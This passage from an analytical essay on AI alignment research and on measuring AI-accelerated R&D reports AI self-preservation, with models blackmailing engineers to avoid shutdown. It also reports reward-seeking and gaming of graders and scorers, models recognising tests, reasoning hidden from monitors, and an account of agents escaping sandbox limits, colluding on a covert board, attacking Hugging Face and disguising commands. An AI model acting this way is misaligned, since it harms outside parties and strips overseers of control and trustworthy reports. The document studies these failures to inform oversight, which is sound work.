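### Narrow training with broad effects

The GPT-4o update changed the kind of behaviour that OpenAI was adjusting, but training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code containing a security hole that the user was not told about. The trained model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as that AI should enslave people. It did this in about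 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for a developer that relies on people to spot bad examples. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model saw no bad examples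 and only received higher scores for wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues then compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after training. They found a pattern that was also active when the model read text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, and that acting like a bad one was an easy way to fit the new examples.

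The damage was easy to repair in their experiments, since 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Later work makes both the damage and the repair look less dependable:

- According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one attempt to replicate the effect found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models with downloadable weights, mostly the largest.
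- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples repaired a model almost at once. Most of this turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data. With the lengths equalised, the models could go bad and recover repeatedly.
- *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common repairs can leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the original training. A repaired model might answer ordinary questions well and misbehave when the prompt looks like a coding template.
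- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of bad answers can hide a large change in one particular behaviour.

These results weaken any claim that a little bad data will reliably ruin a model. But whether a batch of data has broad effects seems to depend on the size of the model and on details as trivial as answer length. That makes the developer's task harder, because nobody could have predicted this from the written aim or the data.

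### Training on reasons

Anthropic has had some success in making good behaviour spread in the same way. In invented scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, while the scenarios gave the model email and other tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

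The obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it resisted the temptation, helped surprisingly little. Training on answers in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In the most efficient training data, a person described their own dilemma and the model gave careful advice, without facing any temptation itself. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training, averaged over scenarios that invited blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

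| Extra training | Text (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | about 30 | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | 1 |
| Advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

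Training a model on scenarios like those in a test also means that developers can no longer rely on the test to reveal misbehaviour. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. The training improves the score but leaves the model much the same. Kutasov and colleagues therefore judge a method by how well it works in situations unlike the training data.

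In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment in which models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored much the same on realistic tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The effects that did appear tended to vanish after the model learned to reason. The two experiments used different models and documents, so they don't directly contradict each other. A more important difference may be that the reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment was itself meant to make the model harmless. Good behaviour survives such training more easily than training that rewards only success at a task.

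Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. They also say that Anthropic's checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

### Better scores and poor generalisation

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

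A few weeks later, on 3 December, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, published a less reassuring account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

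A developer that finds a bad behaviour, builds a test for it and trains until the rate falls will have a good record on the behaviours it has found. This is useful, and a drop from 39 percent to 3 is large. But the score on a known problem is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a situation nobody has thought of, because that depends on how far the training carries over. The experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 show this on a small scale, since training data that looked equally virtuous left the model misbehaving in anywhere from 1 to 19 percent of scenarios.

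Even a low rate can be too high for a company that runs many agents. At 3.1 percent, 1,000 agents in situations like those in the test would produce about 31 violations. Real work presumably offers fewer temptations, but a company's research agents do far more than 1,000 tasks.

### Behaving well for the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever answers the grader, a program or model, scores highly. The model can learn to do what its developer wants, or it can learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader gives high scores to what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do.

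Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then got a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish without that tool. If the model cares about what the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently, and the size of the difference is

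$$\text{gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

From an early version to a late one, the rate of broken promises rose from 40 to 87 percent in the first case but fell from 24 to 9 percent in the second. The gap between the two cases grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Testing only the second case would have made the late version look more honest than the early one.

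To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers applied it to a different model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to capture). On a question of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points to 86 after the training.

The o3 versions came from a run that included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The strength of the trend also varied from task to task. Still, nobody at OpenAI set out to teach the model to aim for what graders reward, and it apparently did so increasingly as it got better at its tasks. Safety training may not remove this tendency. If the training uses another grader, a model can learn what that grader rewards. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026),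 warns that such training may change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward.

### When a model suspects a test

Developers test a model's behaviour to predict how it will act afterwards, and that prediction is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models did.

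Suppose a model misuses its access in 10 percent of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 96 percent of test cases as tests, 1,000 test cases would produce about four incidents. In real use, 1,000 situations would produce about 100 incidents if the model treated them all as real. A developer relying on the tests would underestimate the rate of misuse by a factor of 25, and running more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

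A model that remarks that a scenario looks artificial may have good values and behave exactly as it would have anyway, but the test can't distinguish it from one that behaves well because somebody may be watching. Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise even the tests for reward-seeking as tests, and side with the user because they expected a grader to prefer that. This is partly why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

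A developer could look at the model's written reasoning for signs that suspicion changed the decision. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on ways to directly monitor the activity inside a model. Such methods might show whether a model would have acted differently if no one had been watching, though they are much less mature than reading text.

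### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, several of these failures happened together while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

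The agents were trying to get a good score. Cotra (2026) investigated their attack on Hugging Face with others from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and describes the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. About 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They had already discovered how to get the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version of the scorer it was using didn't make this check, so none of this improved the agents' scores.

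OpenAI's investigation found the beginnings of this behaviour in training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, for example by looking for hidden files or the code that scored them, and training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this grew out of other training in which agents were allowed to work together. The written aim was for agents to stay within their task, but the scores rewarded solving it, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

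Some agents looked at the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and did not take part. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent wrote that it could, even though the other agent had no authority to give permission.

People had expected something of this kind. In May, METR had published a study of the most capable internal models at four companies, which it had been given access to earlier in the year. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought that they could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation, but that sturdier ones would become much more plausible within months. Even well-informed people did not foresee the form it took.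 Cotra, who has spent years on such risks, began the investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately. She had not expected the scale, the organised messaging, agents that sacrificed their own tasks to help the group, or their work on ways to fake records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts her team examined contained commands that the agents had disguised.

OpenAI also had direct evidence beforehand. In late May, one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, agent activity overloaded an internal service, which broke down. Security staff repaired it, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed because the people in charge did not understand the messages. The agents built a new board within days. An alarm led to an investigation on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting. By comparison, the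 flattering GPT-4o, which was released to the public, had lasted five days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, they flagged the activity early enough to have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure in the same test when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is encouraging about the products, but it also means that a model's good conduct can depend heavily on such instructions and software, which internal research often removes.

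Besides the shutdown and the pause in training, OpenAI made several lasting changes. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It isolates experiments more strictly, and staff must pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alarms unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In training, it has begun to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. Most of these measures improve detection and containment. Those that aim to change the model's goals face the same difficulty as all the training described above, because the next incident may not resemble this one.

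### When models build their successors

A model that writes the training data, runs the experiments and grades the results for its successor can pass on its faults. Faults mostly do not carry over when people do this work.

Models can pick up traits from training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any list that did not follow a strict format, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before the training. The researchers repeated the experiment using lists written by a model trained on insecure code, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on these lists still gave malicious answers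 to almost 10 percent of unrelated questions. Inspecting the lists would not have revealed the trait, because it was not in the meaning of the numbers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's output can't move a student with the same starting weights away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. So a successor that a company pretrains from scratch should be less likely to inherit traits this way. The risk is greatest if the company keeps improving the same model, which would also let it avoid long training runs and speed up self-improvement.

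Bad habits can also spread through messages between agents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents which had discovered a forbidden route to the internet shared it on the message board for others to use. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began looking for passwords and access that might be useful to the group. If agents like these ran a company's experiments, a few of them could lower the quality of the evidence the company uses to choose its next model.

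Models can also help to find and repair faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on larger models and in tests the agents had not used. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that such tests are only stand-ins for real misconduct, and that nobody checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training. The agents had a benchmark for each problem, so the work shows that AI can help with faults people already know how to measure, but the faults that matter most for inheritance are the ones the checks miss.

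Even a small chance of missing one adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation has a 5 percent chance of acquiring a serious fault that the checks don't catch. If the generations are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or about 40 percent. At one generation a year, a company would have a decade in which to discover the problem. A fast loop might go through all ten in the time it now takes to notice one.

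Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the risk could be lower or higher. If the 5 percent is the chance that the company's tests share one blind spot, and the training method produces that fault every time, then the chance of missing a fault in ten generations is still 5 percent, but if the blind spot exists, all ten models have the fault. If the models get better at recognising tests, the chance of missing a fault will grow with each generation. The table gives some alternatives, which are also based on invented figures.

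| Assumption | Chance of at least one missed fault in ten generations (%) |
|---|---|
| One blind spot that affects every generation or none | 5 |
| 5 percent each time, independently | 40 |
| Rises by one point a generation, from 5 to 14 percent | 63 |
| 5 percent, plus a second check that catches 80 percent of what the first misses | 10 |
| The same, but the second check can't see half of those faults either | 26 |

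A second check on a model's behaviour is therefore much more useful if it would miss problems for different reasons from the first. Another set of artificial scenarios may add little if the model recognises both sets as tests. Monitoring the model's real work or examining its internal activity is more likely to catch problems the first check missed.

Later checks can help too. Suppose the risk of a new fault stays at 5 percent per generation, but the checks on each later generation have a 50 percent chance of finding and removing any fault still present. The chance that the tenth model has a fault is then only about 10 percent, though the chance that some model had one along the way is still 40 percent. This assumes the checks stay equally good. If the faulty model helps write its successor's tests or grade the answers, the checks could become less likely to catch the fault, and if they never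 catch it, the tenth model's risk is back at 40 percent. A company can partly protect itself by having people, or a model with different starting weights, do some of the checking. Either would be less likely to share the fault, but people would slow the loop, and the other model may have faults of its own.

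## How well developers measure their own acceleration

A company's acceleration is how many times faster capability is growing than in an earlier period, and it partly determines how many successors the company builds before noticing a fault. Suppose a company expects a dangerous capability to arrive after twelve more months of progress at last year's pace, and needs six months to prepare. If it is moving 1.3 times as fast as last year, it has about nine months. At twice last year's pace it has six, and at three times it has only four. Once AI does much of the research, a company that misjudges its acceleration will also get the timing of its other forecasts wrong.

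Outsiders can't measure acceleration in time, because a model may spend months helping to build its successor before the public sees it. The company has to measure itself, and the answer depends heavily on what it counts. These are some of the figures for Anthropic in 2026, each relative to an earlier period or to working without AI:

| Quantity | Date | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | April to June | 8 times |
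| Researchers' estimates of their own output (median of a poll) | March | 4 times |
| Staff estimates of their own speed (average of informal polls) | October | about 12 times |
| Speed of a program that trains a small model, after Claude rewrote it | April | 52 times |
| Rate at which an index of its models' test scores rises | Year to October | 1.9 times |

Only the last figure, which METR calculated, measures acceleration. The others cover parts of the work, and a company can do one part far faster without finishing the next model much sooner.

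### Asking people and timing them

The simplest method is to ask staff how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR tested how reliable such answers are. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

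So a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmer thought it had taken 80. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and some of the programmers had little practice with them, so the slowdown is out of date, but the finding that programmers overestimate their speed with AI may well have lasted longer.

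METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, but some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed away or held back the tasks where it would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it could not time people reliably when they ran several agents at once. Programmers from the original group now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the real benefit had grown since early 2025 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. A randomised trial is the best of these methods in principle, but it gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because it needs people willing to work without it.

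Anthropic's March poll asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was four times as much, but the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. Dividing by 1.5 would give about 2.7, though nobody knows whether people misjudge a large benefit by the same factor as a small one. An earlier system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, had reported a median of two and a mean above three among heavy users. The forum commenter wunan, in *wunan's Shortform*, didn't believe it, for the same reason.

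### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also describes the baseline inconsistently, once as 2024 and once as 2021 to 2025.

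Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much it overstates. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. If $c$ is the increase in code and $n$ the increase in all other work, a standard economic formula for their total useful output is

$$U = c^{0.5}\, n^{0.5}$$

With $c = 8$ and $n = 1$, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. An obvious objection is that the formula fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as deciding what to test. Kwa found that this matters surprisingly little, as long as people divide their time sensibly. All three cases here produce eight times as much code:

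| Can code replace other work? | Coding is faster by | Share of time now spent coding (%) | Total output rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17 | 2.7 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50 | 2.8 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83 | 2.9 times |

In the top row, people code extremely fast but soon run out of useful things to code, so they spend most of their time on other work. In the bottom row, they code less than five times as fast but do little else.

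The larger doubts are about the code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as verbose as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and $U$ falls to 2.1. Much of the new code may also have little value. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one kind of error a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic had been willing to leave that work undone. A colleague of Kwa's thought that, after adjusting for both verbosity and low value, the rise might be only about 2.5-fold, which gives a $U$ of 1.6. Kwa still thinks $U$ is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable guess, and he points out that any help with work other than coding would raise it.

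Making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has suggested estimating the speed-up in research by raising the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55. That would reduce Kwa's 2.8 to 1.8 and his colleague's 1.6 to 1.3.

Code counts have since become even harder to interpret. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. If the changes had stayed as large and as useful, and the number of engineers had not grown, Kwa's formula would put researchers at nearly ten times their old output. More likely, agents were making many changes that nobody would have bothered with before.

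### What Anthropic reported before November

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and thought that the evidence did not support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could speed up research substantially long before that.

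METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In April, Anthropic wrote that the effect of AI on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In the public version of its next risk report, in August, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the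 private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. But two was the number in Anthropic's own safety policy, and readers of the public report could not have known that the company was so close to it. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

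Anthropic also gave estimates in its system cards. Mowshowitz cites one of at least 1.5 in September's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7 in a card for a smaller Haiku model.

### METR's November assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the conditions under which METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 of its employees. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The team saw scores for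 unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, and Anthropic refused some of the team's requests for data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. It combines many benchmarks by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit all the scores. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable methods, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

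The method matters so much because a difficulty scale has no natural unit. Suppose models gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If the newest benchmarks are closer in difficulty to the older ones than the index assumes, the second gain might be only 11 points, and nearly all the acceleration disappears. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also exaggerate the rise. If the company's usual pace was 20 percent faster than METR measured, 1.9 becomes 1.6.

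Pretraining loss would avoid the problem of benchmark difficulty. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, after OpenAI had published its own. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss any acceleration in the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

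METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training computation, but much less sure about everything else. Factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write and now tried them, because having Claude write them took almost no effort. Another thought that hiring was probably the main cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration across the field in three of its four measures of capability, and the change seemed to come from reasoning models. A new training method can make a measure of capability rise faster even if AI does none of the research.

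The change may also have been a one-time jump caused by a single strong model, after which the old pace would return. METR thinks the newest internal models make a lasting change of pace more likely. It saw no clear sign in the public data that the pace was still increasing, although Zinner quotes METR as saying that some of the redacted evidence made this more plausible.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) lists the redacted material, which includes detailed estimates of AI's contribution, data on better algorithms, intermediate measures from training and forecasts for future models. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter, saying that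 the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

Outsiders can therefore partly check the 1.9 figure, but they have to take the 80 percent on trust. METR has a good record and was willing to say publicly that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. Still, a subjective estimate from undisclosed evidence is a weak basis for further calculation.

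### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computation in training and because better methods get more out of it. If growth in computation hasn't changed, better methods must supply all the extra progress. Where each source used to supply half, methods now have to improve three times as fast, since $0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$. Where methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.
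2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, it takes more labour just to maintain it, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

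She means that it is as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. This helps more than having ten times as many researchers, because people on large teams slow one another down.

The first step assumes that a point on the index always represents the same combined improvement in training computation and methods. If newer points are easier to gain, the index overstates the acceleration, and the later steps carry that error forward. The second step assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth only for training, and Zinner points out that the computation Anthropic spends on agents, experiments and search could still have grown faster. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast and Anthropic also has twice the computing power for experiments that the old trend predicted, the required increase in labour falls from 6.3 times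 to 3.1 times. The third step needs an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is highly uncertain, as work with the growth models has shown.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range, assuming that methods previously supplied half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Acceleration of capability | Methods improve faster by | Researchers' labour is more productive by |
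|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten agrees surprisingly well with staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 in October. But staff voted in those polls by emoji on Slack, the company's chat service, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 to 3 doesn't contradict Cotra's, because it is for the spring and counts only help with coding. For both to be right, though, AI would need to have become much more useful within about six months, or already have been helping a great deal with work other than coding. METR's interviews give some support to the second possibility, but not to a multiplier as precise as ten.

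Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatically faster progress in its own policy. Anthropic had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this change on its expectations for future models and its overall pace rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

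### What forecasters had expected

Few specialists had predicted a doubling this early. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected any substantial acceleration. After Anthropic's figures on code came out, Kwa had written that research might reach twice its old speed in the next year or so. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same in public for months.

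If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone brought it to 1.8 times the old level. The extra progress from AI was then about three to five times what Greenblatt expected. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old level, the low end of METR's range, the same share means AI alone brought it to 1.24 times, and his forecast was right. Forecasters therefore probably underestimated acceleration, as they had underestimated most test scores, but the public evidence can't establish this.

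### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an article by the news site Decrypt, reports that the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

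Google DeepMind had a high share of AI-written code and a steady index, which is good evidence against inferring acceleration from that share. It isn't evidence that Anthropic is wrong about its own acceleration, because the two companies may use agents differently and their indexes may not be comparable. A steady index also doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be what has kept progress from slowing.

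That may reconcile the October finding with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may also have changed by then, or he may have been speaking loosely. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than an internal index, but outsiders can't examine Google DeepMind's index the way METR examined Anthropic's.

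### How large an error is still plausible

The best-studied company could plausibly be working at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace, so the central estimate of 2 may be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The acceleration due to AI is less certain, and could be as low as 1.15 if the total is 1.3 and AI caused half of the increase, or as high as 2.6 if the total is 3 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Estimates of how much more productive the researchers have become could reasonably differ by a factor of ten.

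These ranges come from eleven weeks of work by outside specialists with unusual access. A company that relied on its own surveys or code counts could produce considerably worse estimates, especially if it treated them as measures of acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would help outsiders see that something is changing. But Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the share of research performed by AI could rise a long way without any acceleration, so developers would also need to publish a measure of capability.

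The delay in measuring may matter as much as the size of the error. An index shows a change of pace only after several new models have come out above the old trend. Anthropic's index began to rise faster around October 2025. In April 2026 the company still described the effect of AI as well short of a doubling, and in November METR published its estimate that the pace had doubled. By then Anthropic's models had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate. If the pace doubled again and the next measurement took as long, they would make about four years' worth before anyone could confirm it.

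## What would justify trusting a developer to proceed

A company that takes a year to confirm a change in its own pace has weak foresight, but that may not matter if it can catch its mistakes in time. Nobody at OpenAI foresaw that an update would make GPT-4o flatter people, and the company still undid it within days. A developer could reasonably go ahead without knowing what its next model will do if four conditions hold:

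1. Warning signs appear well before any harm that nobody can undo.
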